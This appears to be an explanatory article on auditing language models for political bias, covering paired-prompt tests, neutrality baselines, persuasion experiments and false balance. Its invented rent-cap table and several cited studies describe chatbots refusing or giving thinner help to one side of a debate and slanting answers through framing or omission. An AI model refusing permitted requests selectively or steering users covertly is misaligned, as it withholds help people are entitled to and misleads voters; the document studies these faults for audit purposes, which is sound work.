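# Auditing language models for bias in public debate: tests, access, disclosure and democratic control

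## What discursive bias is and what an audit of it does

A large language model is a program that learns to write by training on an enormous body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and search engines now place model-written summaries above their links. People use both to ask about candidates, taxes, immigration and other contested subjects. Discursive bias is a systematic tendency in a model's outputs to favour some positions in public debate through framing, emphasis, omission, uneven help or refusal. In an audit, someone other than the developer tests for that tendency against stated criteria and produces findings that others can check.

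Discursive bias is systematic, meaning that it is a lean that persists over many answers. A chatbot words its reply differently each time, so one lopsided answer proves little. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, use the term "communication bias" for nearly the same thing. They distinguish it from data bias (skewed training text, which is one possible cause) and from automation bias (users' readiness to accept a machine's output without scrutiny, which makes the effects worse).

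### Five slanted answers to one question

Suppose a city is about to vote on capping yearly rent increases at 3%. Supporters argue that a cap keeps tenants in their homes, and opponents argue that it discourages building and repair. Residents ask a chatbot about it. The answers below are invented, and all lean towards the cap to make them easy to compare. The same devices work just as well in the other direction.

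| Form | Invented answer | Where the slant lies |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded framing | "The cap would shield families from landlords who squeeze them for profit." | The description uses one side's vocabulary. An opponent would speak of owners covering their costs. |
| Uneven emphasis | "Tenants would get predictable rents, children could stay at their schools, and pensioners could plan ahead. Some owners object." | Both sides appear, but only one gets reasons. |
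| Omission | "Supporters point to tenants whose rents have outrun their wages. Under the plan, rents could rise by at most 3% a year." | The argument about building and repair is missing. |
| Weaker help | To a request for a speech in favour, a full page. To a request for a speech against: "You could mention costs, though many tenants would disagree." | One side gets a usable speech and the other gets a hint with a rebuttal attached. |
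| Refusal | To the request for a speech against: "I'd rather not write material on a divisive issue." The request for a speech in favour met no such objection. | The chatbot applies a rule about divisive issues to one side only. |

A reader who knows the housing debate could spot the first three in a single answer. Weaker help and one-sided refusal are different, because each resident sees only the reply to their own request, and a thin speech looks like a chatbot having a bad day. They show up only when somebody sends both requests and compares. Auditors therefore use paired prompts, two requests on one topic that are alike except that they come from opposing sides. (Had the chatbot refused both speeches, people would disagree about whether that was neutral, a dispute that the next section takes up.)

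Framing of this sort occurs in real model output. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, most of them now old. In one case, the human-written summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages. One system's summary of the same article used the phrase "a growing scandal". Both sentences fit the facts, so a check for accuracy would pass both.

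### Factual error and discrimination are separate faults

Much testing of chatbots before elections looks for mistakes. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers how well AI platforms answer practical questions such as how to register and where to vote. In *Voters are using AI to fact check*, the British think tank Demos reports that AI services gave misinformation in response to 34% of its questions about three Scottish constituencies, including invented scandals, wrong election dates and a false claim that voters needed identification. These faults are serious, but a wrong date misleads supporters of every party alike, and anyone can correct it against an official record. Auditors have no such record to check when they judge how much space an answer should give to the case against a rent cap.

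The two faults overlap when errors fall more heavily on one side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for candidates in three countries and found that those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In that case, an error count broken down by side is evidence about slant. It can't be the only evidence, because arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as David Rand, a senior author of the study, put it in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

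Discrimination against social groups wrongs people. A model discriminates if it scores a job application lower because the name suggests a certain ethnicity, whatever the political views of anyone involved. Discursive bias concerns positions, which people of any group may hold. To test for discrimination, an auditor changes the group and keeps the request the same, whereas a test for discursive bias involves changing the position. A model can pass either test and fail the other.

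### How a model comes to lean

A model can acquire a slant without anyone intending it. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) explains that in pretraining, a model learns from vast quantities of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. If that text argues one side of a question more often or more skilfully, the model's predictions will tend to favour that side.

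Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. People write sample answers for the model to imitate. Others compare pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. The raters' tastes and the company's instructions to them both shape the model. Yujin Potter and colleagues found in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) that 18 models preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump in a simulated vote, and that the lean was stronger in post-trained models than in their base versions. The training text therefore doesn't explain all of the bias. Kuenzler and Schmid point out that training meant to limit certain kinds of content can inadvertently add bias, and that some leanings may come from deliberate company decisions.

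Three more things shape the answer after training ends. The provider starts the conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user often can't see. If the model searches the web, the answer depends partly on which pages the search returns. User memory carries over material from a person's earlier conversations, so two people can get different answers to the same question. These may all be absent when researchers query a model through its API, the programming interface that most audit software uses. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a group at Princeton University, criticises existing audits on this ground.

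### Why slant in private conversations is a public matter

Lazar and Manuali describe an "informal public sphere" between governments and the people they serve, where communities look for information, form publics and hold leaders to account. Chatbots are now part of it. Unlike a partisan newspaper, which anyone can buy and complain about, a chatbot gives each answer to one person. A few products also reach a great many people. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% used chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT. It also found that 42% searched for information with chatbots, 13% got news from them, and 60% read AI summaries in search results.

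Estimates of how many people use chatbots for election information depend heavily on the question asked. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) put the share at 8% of US adults in mid-October, three weeks before the midterms. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a much higher figure, 40%, from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. In May, 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves at most 44% who ever do. These results probably differ because the polls measure different things. Ever using a chatbot to learn about politics covers far more than using one now for this year's elections.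 Voters who read an AI summary above their search results may also not count that as using a chatbot.

Some voters use language models for advice on how to vote as well as to look up dates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to vote strategically in the Los Angeles mayoral primary because she hoped to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. This answer served her stated aim, so it isn't evidence of slant by itself. It would be evidence of slant if Claude gave vaguer advice, or none, to a conservative voter who made the equivalent request on the other side.

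### Whether chatbots move opinions

Experiments leave little doubt that language models can change people's views on policy. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 4,829 participants. People who read model-written messages changed their attitudes, even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban.

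Lin and colleagues randomly assigned participants to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, more than 2,300 Americans took part, exchanging three rounds of messages with the model. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than political video advertisements typically have. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points. About a third of the initial shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. However, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that the effects may not carry over to real political settings.

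*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared the persuasive effect of a conversation about British political issues with that of a fixed message from the same model. Conversation was 2.94 percentage points more persuasive with GPT-4o and 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5, or 41% and 52% in relative terms. These figures imply an effect of about 7 points for the fixed message and a little over 10 for the conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained. By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found neither interactive nor personally tailored messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one. An experiment can easily miss a gap of three points, so the results may be compatible, but it is less certain that conversation adds to a model's persuasiveness than that models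 can persuade people at all.

Opinion scales are also an unreliable guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which brief conversations raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but the kinds of conversation that most changed people's views of a petition were not reliably the ones that got them to sign it.

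A larger difference between this research and an audit is that in most of these experiments the researchers told the model to persuade. A model answering an everyday question about a rent cap has no such instruction, so the results probably overstate the effect of ordinary slant. *Hidden Persuaders* comes closer to everyday use. Potter and colleagues had 935 registered US voters hold five exchanges with a model that had not been told to persuade, and about 20% of the Trump supporters reduced their support afterwards. This before-and-after change is weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group. A model can also influence people without slant. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, in which people who used a nonpartisan chatbot reported stronger intentions to vote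 and warmer feelings towards the other side's supporters.

Uncertainty about how many voters use chatbots matters as much as uncertainty about how much chatbots persuade them, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that slanted answers lead 2 in every 100 users to switch from one candidate to the other. If 8% of voters use chatbots for election information, 0.16% of the electorate switches and the margin moves by 0.32 percentage points. If 40% do, the margin moves by 1.6 points, enough to decide a close race.

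### The audit chain

Developers test their own models for political slant, and such a self-evaluation can be careful and correct. But the company picks the standard, the questions and the grading method, and decides whether to disclose the result. An audit takes those choices away from the company, though often not completely. The Algorithms+Elections Project ran an outside audit of ChatGPT with 160 users, but one of its two AI judges was a model from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The team added a second judge from Anthropic and hid from both judges which answers had drawn on ChatGPT's memory of the user.

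In every audit, someone sets a baseline, chooses prompts, collects answers, grades them, and then publishes the findings, which may or may not have consequences. A flaw at any step can change the audit's conclusion.

The baseline is the standard of neutral behaviour from which an audit measures departures. Pastorino and Moosavi estimate that human writers gave about 53% of political news summaries some interpretive slant. A model that slanted 50% of its summaries would pass an audit that used those writers as the baseline, but half of its summaries would fail if the baseline were plain reporting.

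An audit can find only the faults that its prompts can reveal. If auditors asked the rent-cap chatbot only what the proposal contained, they would not discover that it writes worse speeches for opponents. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that memory changed the slant of answers most for questions about news, so prompts only about candidates' positions would have shown a smaller effect.

The auditor then has to collect the answers that people get when they use the product. A test through the API may leave out the system prompt, search tools and memory that shape those answers, so its result, whether a pass or a fail, may not apply to the product.

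Grading can reverse an audit's result even when every earlier step is sound. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, three language models voted on whether each summary was framed, and human experts checked 320 of the votes. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" labels and judged 16.3% of the summaries labelled "not framed" to be framed. If 60% of a system's summaries were labelled "framed", the corrected rate would be 0.60 × 77.8% + 0.40 × 16.3%, or about 53%. With a limit of 55%, the system would fail on the raw rate but pass on the corrected one. The result also depends on what is graded. The Princeton judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so an audit that looked only for endorsements would have cleared ChatGPT. The differences they found were small and seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

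Other people can find such faults only if the auditor publishes more than a "passed" verdict. With the prompts, answers and grading rules, a rival team can rerun the test and dispute the result.

An audit's finding may lead to a correction by the developer, a penalty, a lost contract or nothing at all, but if published it can affect users even when no authority acts on it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against people's misconceptions about economics, with instructions to defend the consensus among academic economists and not to fabricate evidence. People who perceived the chatbot as politically biased were less persuaded. Such resistance is a useful defence when an audit has correctly found a slant, but a mistaken finding will lead people to discount answers that deserved their trust.

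## What counts as a neutral answer

An audit measures slant as a distance from a baseline, so the auditor must first decide what a neutral model would do. Researchers have used at least six baselines, which often give different estimates of how far a model leans and sometimes of which direction it leans.

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor asks a chatbot 100 times whether it supports a proposed carbon tax and accepts only yes or no. The chatbot answers yes 60 times. In surveys, 62% of the public, 48% of legislators and 75% of relevant experts support the tax.

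| Baseline | Neutral share of yes answers | The chatbot's distance from it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | 62% | −2 points | Near neutral |
| Legislators | 48% | +12 points | Too favourable |
| Experts | 75% | −15 points | Too unfavourable |
| Parity between the sides | 50% | +10 points | Too favourable |

Chance can explain some of these gaps. With 100 answers, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or just under 10 points. The gap from public opinion is well within that margin, the gap from parity is right at its edge, and the gaps from legislators and experts are outside it. With 1,000 answers, the margin would shrink to about 3 points and the departure from parity would be clear. But no number of answers would reconcile the legislators' baseline with the experts', because correcting the model toward one would move it away from the other.

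Requiring a yes or no also limits what the test can measure. If the chatbot had set out both sides in all 100 answers, there would be no share to put in the table. And a chatbot that matched public opinion exactly would still give 62 people a flat yes and 38 a flat no.

### Equal treatment of opposing requests

Under this baseline, a model is neutral if it does for one side whatever it does for the other. Auditors test this with paired prompts and don't need a poll or a view on who is right. Anthropic's standard of "even-handedness" is of this type.

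A model can also serve as its own baseline. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. They then repeated the vote, changing the prompt only to say that a particular party had proposed the motion. Their index is the share of motions a model supports with the party's name attached, minus the share it supports with no name. If a model backs 600 of 1,000 unlabelled motions but only 540 when they are attributed to Vox, a far-right Spanish party, the index for Vox is −6 percentage points. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini supported markedly fewer motions when they were attributed to right-wing parties. Llama 2 supported more motions when they were attributed to most kinds of party. All the models were small or old, so the method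 is of more lasting interest than the scores.

A chatbot can treat both sides equally and still serve both badly. Suppose the rent-cap chatbot of the previous section had refused to write a speech for either side. It would pass a paired test, and Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, list refusal as one way to approximate neutrality. Under the standards in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), however, writing the requested argument is neutral and refusing to write it is a failure of neutrality. The second view seems more convincing for ordinary political requests, because a campaign with paid speechwriters loses little when the chatbot refuses both sides, while a group of volunteers may lose its only help.

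Someone also has to decide which requests count as opposites. A request for evidence that vaccines are safe is worded as the opposite of a request for evidence that they are dangerous, but few doctors would want equally strong answers to both.

### The distribution of public opinion

In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a tool that compares models' answers with opinion polls. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), the team tested nine models on nearly 1,500 multiple-choice questions from a Pew Research survey panel. They measured how closely each model's spread of answers matched those of the US population and 60 demographic groups, whether prompting could make a model answer like a given group, and how consistent its answers were across topics. The answers of models trained only on internet text tended towards the views of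 less educated, lower-income or conservative people. The answers of models refined with human feedback tended towards the views of liberal, better-educated and richer people. Some of the newer models expressed more than 99% approval of President Biden while polls showed a divided country.

Those models are long out of date, but the public opinion baseline is still in use. It appeals to auditors because they can look it up. But a majority can be wrong, or unjust to a minority, and a model that copied the majority's views would reinforce them. Santurkar warned that the dataset "is not a benchmark that should be optimized". It is also unclear whose opinion a model should match, since it can't match the nation and each of 60 groups at once.

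### Parties, parliaments and courts

Parties state their positions publicly, so auditors can compare a model's answers with them directly. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters to parties. They found that models' alignment with the parties depended on the language of the prompt. Chen and colleagues object that such questionnaires have only 20 to 65 statements, which experts pick by hand, and that small changes in wording can reverse a model's answer.

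Chen and colleagues collected 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian ones and 2,480 Spanish ones, and the votes of 9 to 15 parties in each country. They gave the models only the part of each motion that proposes action, because the preambles often contain persuasive language. They found that in all three countries the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with conservative and far-right ones.

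However, a party's votes do not always reflect its beliefs. A governing party may keep a coalition partner happy by voting against a motion it likes. A parliament's makeup also depends on the last election and the electoral system, so its balance of opinion can differ from the public's, as in the carbon tax example.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, show that how partisan a model appears depends heavily on the comparison group. They had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills as a member of Congress, decide 1,749 cases as a Supreme Court justice, and answer 46 survey questions as a voter. Compared with legislators, the models mostly fell between the two parties on the main partisan dimension, though they were liberal on civil rights. Most looked moderate compared with the justices. Compared with 60,000 voters, every model was on the Democratic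 side, and several were more liberal than the average strong Democrat.

Even the ranking of models changed between the two tests. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most conservative models when compared with legislators and among the most liberal when compared with voters. The reverse was true of Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE. The groups answered different questions and the models played different roles, so the choice of group can't explain all of the change. Still, a customer who wanted the less liberal of these two models would pick GLM based on the legislator test and Phi based on the voter test.

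Under any of these baselines, an average can hide opposing leanings. Aldahoul and colleagues also took the users' questions from 1,019 real ChatGPT conversations about politics, put them to five other models and had three AI judges classify the answers. For the 883 conversations on which all three judges gave valid verdicts, the researchers subtracted the share of conservative answers from the share of liberal ones. Grok 4.1 Fast scored +7.1 points and the original ChatGPT answers scored +6.3, but the judges called 80.8% of the ChatGPT answers neutral and only 66.2% of Grok's. Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice, and much of this cancelled out in its overall score.

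### Expert consensus

On factual questions, the consensus of specialists is an obvious baseline. The experiment described earlier, in which ChatGPT defended the consensus of academic economists against popular misconceptions, used this baseline. It works less well for policy questions. Economists can estimate how far a carbon tax would cut emissions and who would pay for it. But whether the cut is worth the cost also depends on how much people care about future generations, poor households and economic freedom, and economists have no special authority on that. The invented figure of 75% mixes the two kinds of judgement, so an auditor can't tell how much of it reflects expertise.

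Experts can instead write the rules that a neutral answer should follow. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes interviews with senior experts that produced a set of editorial standards, ending in a verdict of "approximate neutrality". *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, sorts prompts into types such as factual, directed, loaded, normative and open-ended, with a separate standard for each. If a user asks why the carbon tax is a plot against drivers, the model should correct the premise without favoring the opposite side. If the user asks whether the tax is a good idea, the model should present the positions in balance without steering the user. Under one rule, a model may call an issue nuanced only if it then gives complex content, and not to disguise a one-sided answer.

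These rules are more useful than one definition for all prompts, because neutral behaviour differs between a request for a speech and a request for a fact. They also reflect the outlook of their writers. The rules follow norms from government agencies, political institutions and major news outlets, and many people who think chatbots are biased think those bodies are biased too. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* does not claim that its definitions are the best ones.

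### Slant as users perceive it

Another approach is to let readers judge whether an answer is neutral. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. More than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They saw the strongest lean in OpenAI's models, whose perceived slant was four times that of Google's models. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, users found the answers less biased and of higher quality.

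The best feature of this evidence is that users from both parties agree, since Democrats have little motive to report a left-wing lean that isn't there. But users saw the second-strongest left-wing lean in models from xAI, the maker of Grok, whereas Aldahoul and colleagues found Grok models the most conservative on average. The difference may come from the baseline or from newer versions of Grok.

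Perceptions can also be wrong. Hall concedes that people may see an accurate answer as slanted or an inaccurate one as neutral. Psychologists have often found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. A neutral stance could also reinforce the status quo, which Harrison describes as a kind of slant.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard based on users' reactions. They point out that an answer can have no perceived slant and still satisfy nobody. They define a neutral answer to a controversial question about values as one that each side approves of equally and as much as possible.

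The definition has two steps. The first discards any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The remaining answers form the "Pareto frontier". The second step picks the answer on this frontier with the smallest gap in approval between the sides, which Stray and colleagues call the point of maximum equal approval.

The researchers tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. The prompts came from real Reddit posts, some of them heated. They grouped participants by their position on each issue rather than by party, because views on matters such as the death penalty and labour unions don't fit a left-right scale well. Average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows for five of the eight kinds of answer.

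| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give a paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default answers and the balanced answers have the same gap, 0.01, so a test of slant alone would rate them equally neutral. But the balanced answers did better with both sides, so Grok's are eliminated at the first step. The balanced answer won on 60% of the issues, and no other kind won on more than 15%. The default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama all pleased liberals more on average.

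Balance lowers approval on the most divisive issues. Conservatives' approval on abortion fell by 26% when they read a balanced answer instead of one arguing their side. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". The test also assumes that each issue has two sides and approval is a fair sign of a good answer.

Stray and colleagues criticise developers' own tests for checking only for liberal or conservative slant in the US and for not using human ratings. Those tests have become more common since July 2025, when the White House required government contractors to provide "ideologically neutral" AI.

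### Coverage of all reasonable views

The last baseline is completeness. A model has "Overton pluralism" if its answers cover the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable to voice. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 US participants. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1.0, so a typical answer left out most of the views that participants held.

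Coverage is the share of the views people hold that appear in an answer. A model can inflate it by listing more positions, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs it with "validity", the share of the views in the answer that people hold. If people hold five positions on the carbon tax and an answer lists four positions, three of them real, its coverage is 60% (3/5) and its validity is 75% (3/4). Listing 20 positions that include all five would raise coverage to 100% but lower validity to 25%. Both numbers depend on who drew up the list of five positions that people hold.

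An answer that covers more can seem less neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between Poole-Dayan and colleagues' coverage scores and ratings of political neutrality. Stray and colleagues suggest that one reason is that adding one group's view may put off another. Another possible reason is that long answers are harder to read.

A related test measures which positions a model will argue. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, told 27 models to adopt extreme political roles and write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online quiz with an economic and a social axis. They mapped the positions the essays reached. DeepSeek R1 covered about 1% of the map and Gemini 2.0 Flash covered 67%. Yet with no role assigned, Gemini 2.0 Flash was firmly on the liberal left, so the range of positions a model can argue does not show whether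 its starting position is central.

### Why complete neutrality is out of reach

Each of these baselines fails in some cases, and some philosophers think this is unavoidable. The American political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of state neutrality. Neutrality of procedure means following rules that people can justify without appealing to disputed moral values. Neutrality of aim means doing nothing intended to favour one view of the good life over another. Neutrality of effect means that the state's actions leave no view stronger or weaker than before.

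Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, report that Rawls thought the three kinds of neutrality could not all be achieved at once, and that he called neutrality of effect "undoubtedly impossible". Schools, for example, will always tilt the social climate in some direction. Similarly, a chatbot that accurately explains what a carbon tax would do will change some readers' minds. Stray and colleagues point out that to influence no one, a chatbot would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's view.

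The three kinds of neutrality also differ in how far an auditor can test them. Paired prompts test procedure. Aim depends on the developer's intentions, which outputs alone can't reveal. Testing effect requires an experiment on people, such as the one Aldahoul and colleagues ran with 1,523 Americans. Participants chatted for three minutes with models chosen for their conservative or liberal positions on an issue such as gun control or taxes. When the models had no instruction to argue a side, the researchers detected no movement towards the model's position (an estimated −0.2 percentage points). Instructions to argue a side raised the effect by 10.6 points.

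This is better evidence on ordinary use than *Hidden Persuaders*, which found a shift without such instructions but had no control group. It suggests that a model's writing can favor one side yet change hardly anyone's views in one short chat, though months of use could have a different effect.

Fisher and colleagues also argue that the idea of neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility, that the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and that silence helps whichever side is stronger. They see technical obstacles too, because training data and human raters introduce biases. A model's output is also partly random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular person a slanted answer.

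These arguments show that no model can be neutral in every sense, but not that all models are equally biased. Joseph Raz, another philosopher, also thought complete neutrality was unattainable, but wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". If the rent-cap chatbot starts writing equally good speeches for both sides, it has become more neutral in that respect, even if it still has other faults. An audit only has to measure neutrality in a particular respect, as long as it specifies which one.

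Aldahoul and colleagues go further, arguing that "political bias" means a departure from neutrality, and that since nobody has defined neutrality well, bias has no clear meaning either. They prefer to report only how a model's answers compare with the views of groups of people. This is more careful, but it doesn't solve the auditor's problem, because someone who reads that a model is to the left of the median voter still has to decide whether to object.

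### Eight approximations and their costs

Fisher and colleagues follow Raz and propose eight ways to get closer to neutrality. Four concern a single answer, three concern a system's behaviour over many answers, and one concerns all AI systems together.

| Level | Approximation | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The model declines to answer. | It frustrates users and can withhold information they need, such as what their rights are. |
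| Output | Avoidance | The model gives related information but no direct answer. | A bare fact, such as the current school budget, can read as an endorsement. |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all reasonable views. | Answers grow long, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones. |
| Output | Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its bias. | The slanted content can still do harm. |
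| System | Uniform neutrality | Users get the same answer whoever they are, and similar topics get similar treatment. | The model can't tailor advice, for instance on which candidate suits a user. |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own politics. | It can entrench what users already believe. |
| System | System transparency | The provider publishes the system's known leanings. | A user who knows about a bias can still be swayed by it. |
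| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings compete. | Users need to know the leanings, and most current models lean the same way. |

Each approximation has a formal definition. Uniform neutrality is defined as M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L), meaning that model M gives roughly the same answer to prompt x whether the accompanying information about the user or the topic is K or L. For avoidance, the distance in meaning between the model's answer and a direct answer must exceed a threshold, k. For diversity, the variation among different models' answers must also exceed a threshold. These definitions make the ideas testable but leave open how large k should be and how similar answers must be to count as "roughly the same", and political opponents would disagree about both.

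Fisher and colleagues rate eight approaches to neutrality on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user agency. Some approaches are also incompatible. For example, a model can't give everyone the same answer and mirror each user's politics.

Only the four output-level approximations have been tested. The researchers built a decision tree that assigns a desired response to each type of question, and compared these responses with the behaviour of models from early 2025. The tree prescribes a survey of reasonable views for questions of political opinion. GPT-4o gave one 99.3% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98.0%, Llama 3.3 92.0% and DeepSeek R1 69.1%. R1 took a side in 20.8% of its answers. On 30 harmful political questions, where the tree prescribes refusal, GPT-4o refused all 30 and R1 refused five.

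The most telling results came from 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The tree calls for direct answers to these, on the ground that the rights aren't up for debate. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of the questions directly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for only 8.3% and presented several viewpoints for 68.8%. The same caution earned Claude a high score on political opinion, but it counted as a fault on questions the researchers classed as settled.

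These figures deserve some scepticism. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with its labels only 75% of the time on a small sample. The researchers also chose the desired responses themselves and call them subjective. A score of 99.3% therefore means that a model followed the decision tree, and someone who disagrees with the tree could interpret the score differently.

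### When balance misleads

The human rights results point to the main objection to balance as a standard. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one of them. For example, a report misinforms its readers if it gives one paragraph to the claim that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and another to the claim that he was born in Kenya. Adding a correction may not prevent this harm, as false claims swayed people even alongside a fact-check in research by Barrera and colleagues, which the same work cites.

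This objection applies to equal treatment, coverage and equal approval. Stray and colleagues respond by limiting their standard to questions of value, so they ask whether people favour carbon taxes but not whether the climate is changing. They also expect raters to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave this hypothesis for later work.

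The line between the two kinds of question is in dispute. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists false balance as a form of bias, along with false consensus, in which a model presents a partisan view as something everyone accepts. An auditor can't tell from the text alone whether a one-sided answer rightly avoids false balance or is a case of false consensus, because that depends on the state of the evidence. Stray and colleagues note that people's values affect which sources and methods they find credible, so they may disagree about the evidence too.

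Wikipedia has long faced the same difficulty. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of the two encyclopedias, draws eight criteria from Wikipedia's neutrality policy. A neutral article should present all significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, should not exaggerate fringe views, and should not state seriously contested claims as facts. These rules work well in the Obama case, but applying them depends mostly on judging what counts as "significant", "fringe" or "seriously" contested. Wikipedia's editors can argue over those judgments case by case, while a chatbot has to make them within seconds, on any subject.

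Stray and colleagues suggest a mechanical rule for deciding which groups count as sides. If there are k sides, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population gets a place. With four sides and 1,000 people, a group needs 250 members. The rule takes the decision away from editors and developers, but it ignores evidence, so a falsehood that a quarter of the population believed would earn one of the four places. Stray and colleagues accept this in part, arguing that a dangerous idea with that much support is no longer fringe and that excluded factions tend to turn against democracy. They would make exceptions for cases such as incitement to violence.

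Balance is the wrong standard for a factual matter such as Obama's birthplace, but someone must decide which questions are factual, and may do so to suit their politics. An auditor can at least make these decisions in public, by labelling each prompt as factual, value-based or mixed before the test begins. Critics can then challenge individual labels without rejecting the whole audit. For a mixed question such as a carbon tax, the auditor could check that the model's answer follows the evidence on emissions and is balanced on whether the tax is worthwhile.

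The common fear that models slide into false balance when a user voices scepticism about science has limited support so far. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models and found that none did. Llama instead used phrases asserting a consensus nearly three times as often, with the rate rising from 0.066 to 0.185. That protects accuracy, but sceptics got a different tone from other users, which an auditor who used equal treatment as the baseline would count as a departure.

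### How the centre moves between countries and over time

A model that seems moderate in one country can look partisan in another. Chen and colleagues placed models and parties on the same two scales, one from economic left to right and the other from culturally libertarian to traditional. Political scientists had already rated most of the parties on both scales. The researchers used a regression to predict these ratings from the parties' votes, then applied the same formula to the models' votes.

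In the Netherlands, the models scored about the same as centre-left parties on economics but were much more traditional on culture, at about 5 to 6 where the progressive parties score 1 to 2. In Norway, much the same models landed near the core of the progressive bloc, and in Spain they fell between the moderate left and the centre. The motions differed from country to country. The results also depended on the method, since a simple count of matching votes put the models closest to the Dutch left, with no sign of cultural moderation. An auditor who reported that a model was "centrist" would have to say in which country and by which measure.

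The reference points also shift over time. Chen and colleagues covered just three years of Dutch politics, and in that time two left-wing parties merged and a new party, NSC, appeared. To include NSC in votes held before the party existed, the researchers had to assign it the past votes of its leader, Pieter Omtzigt.

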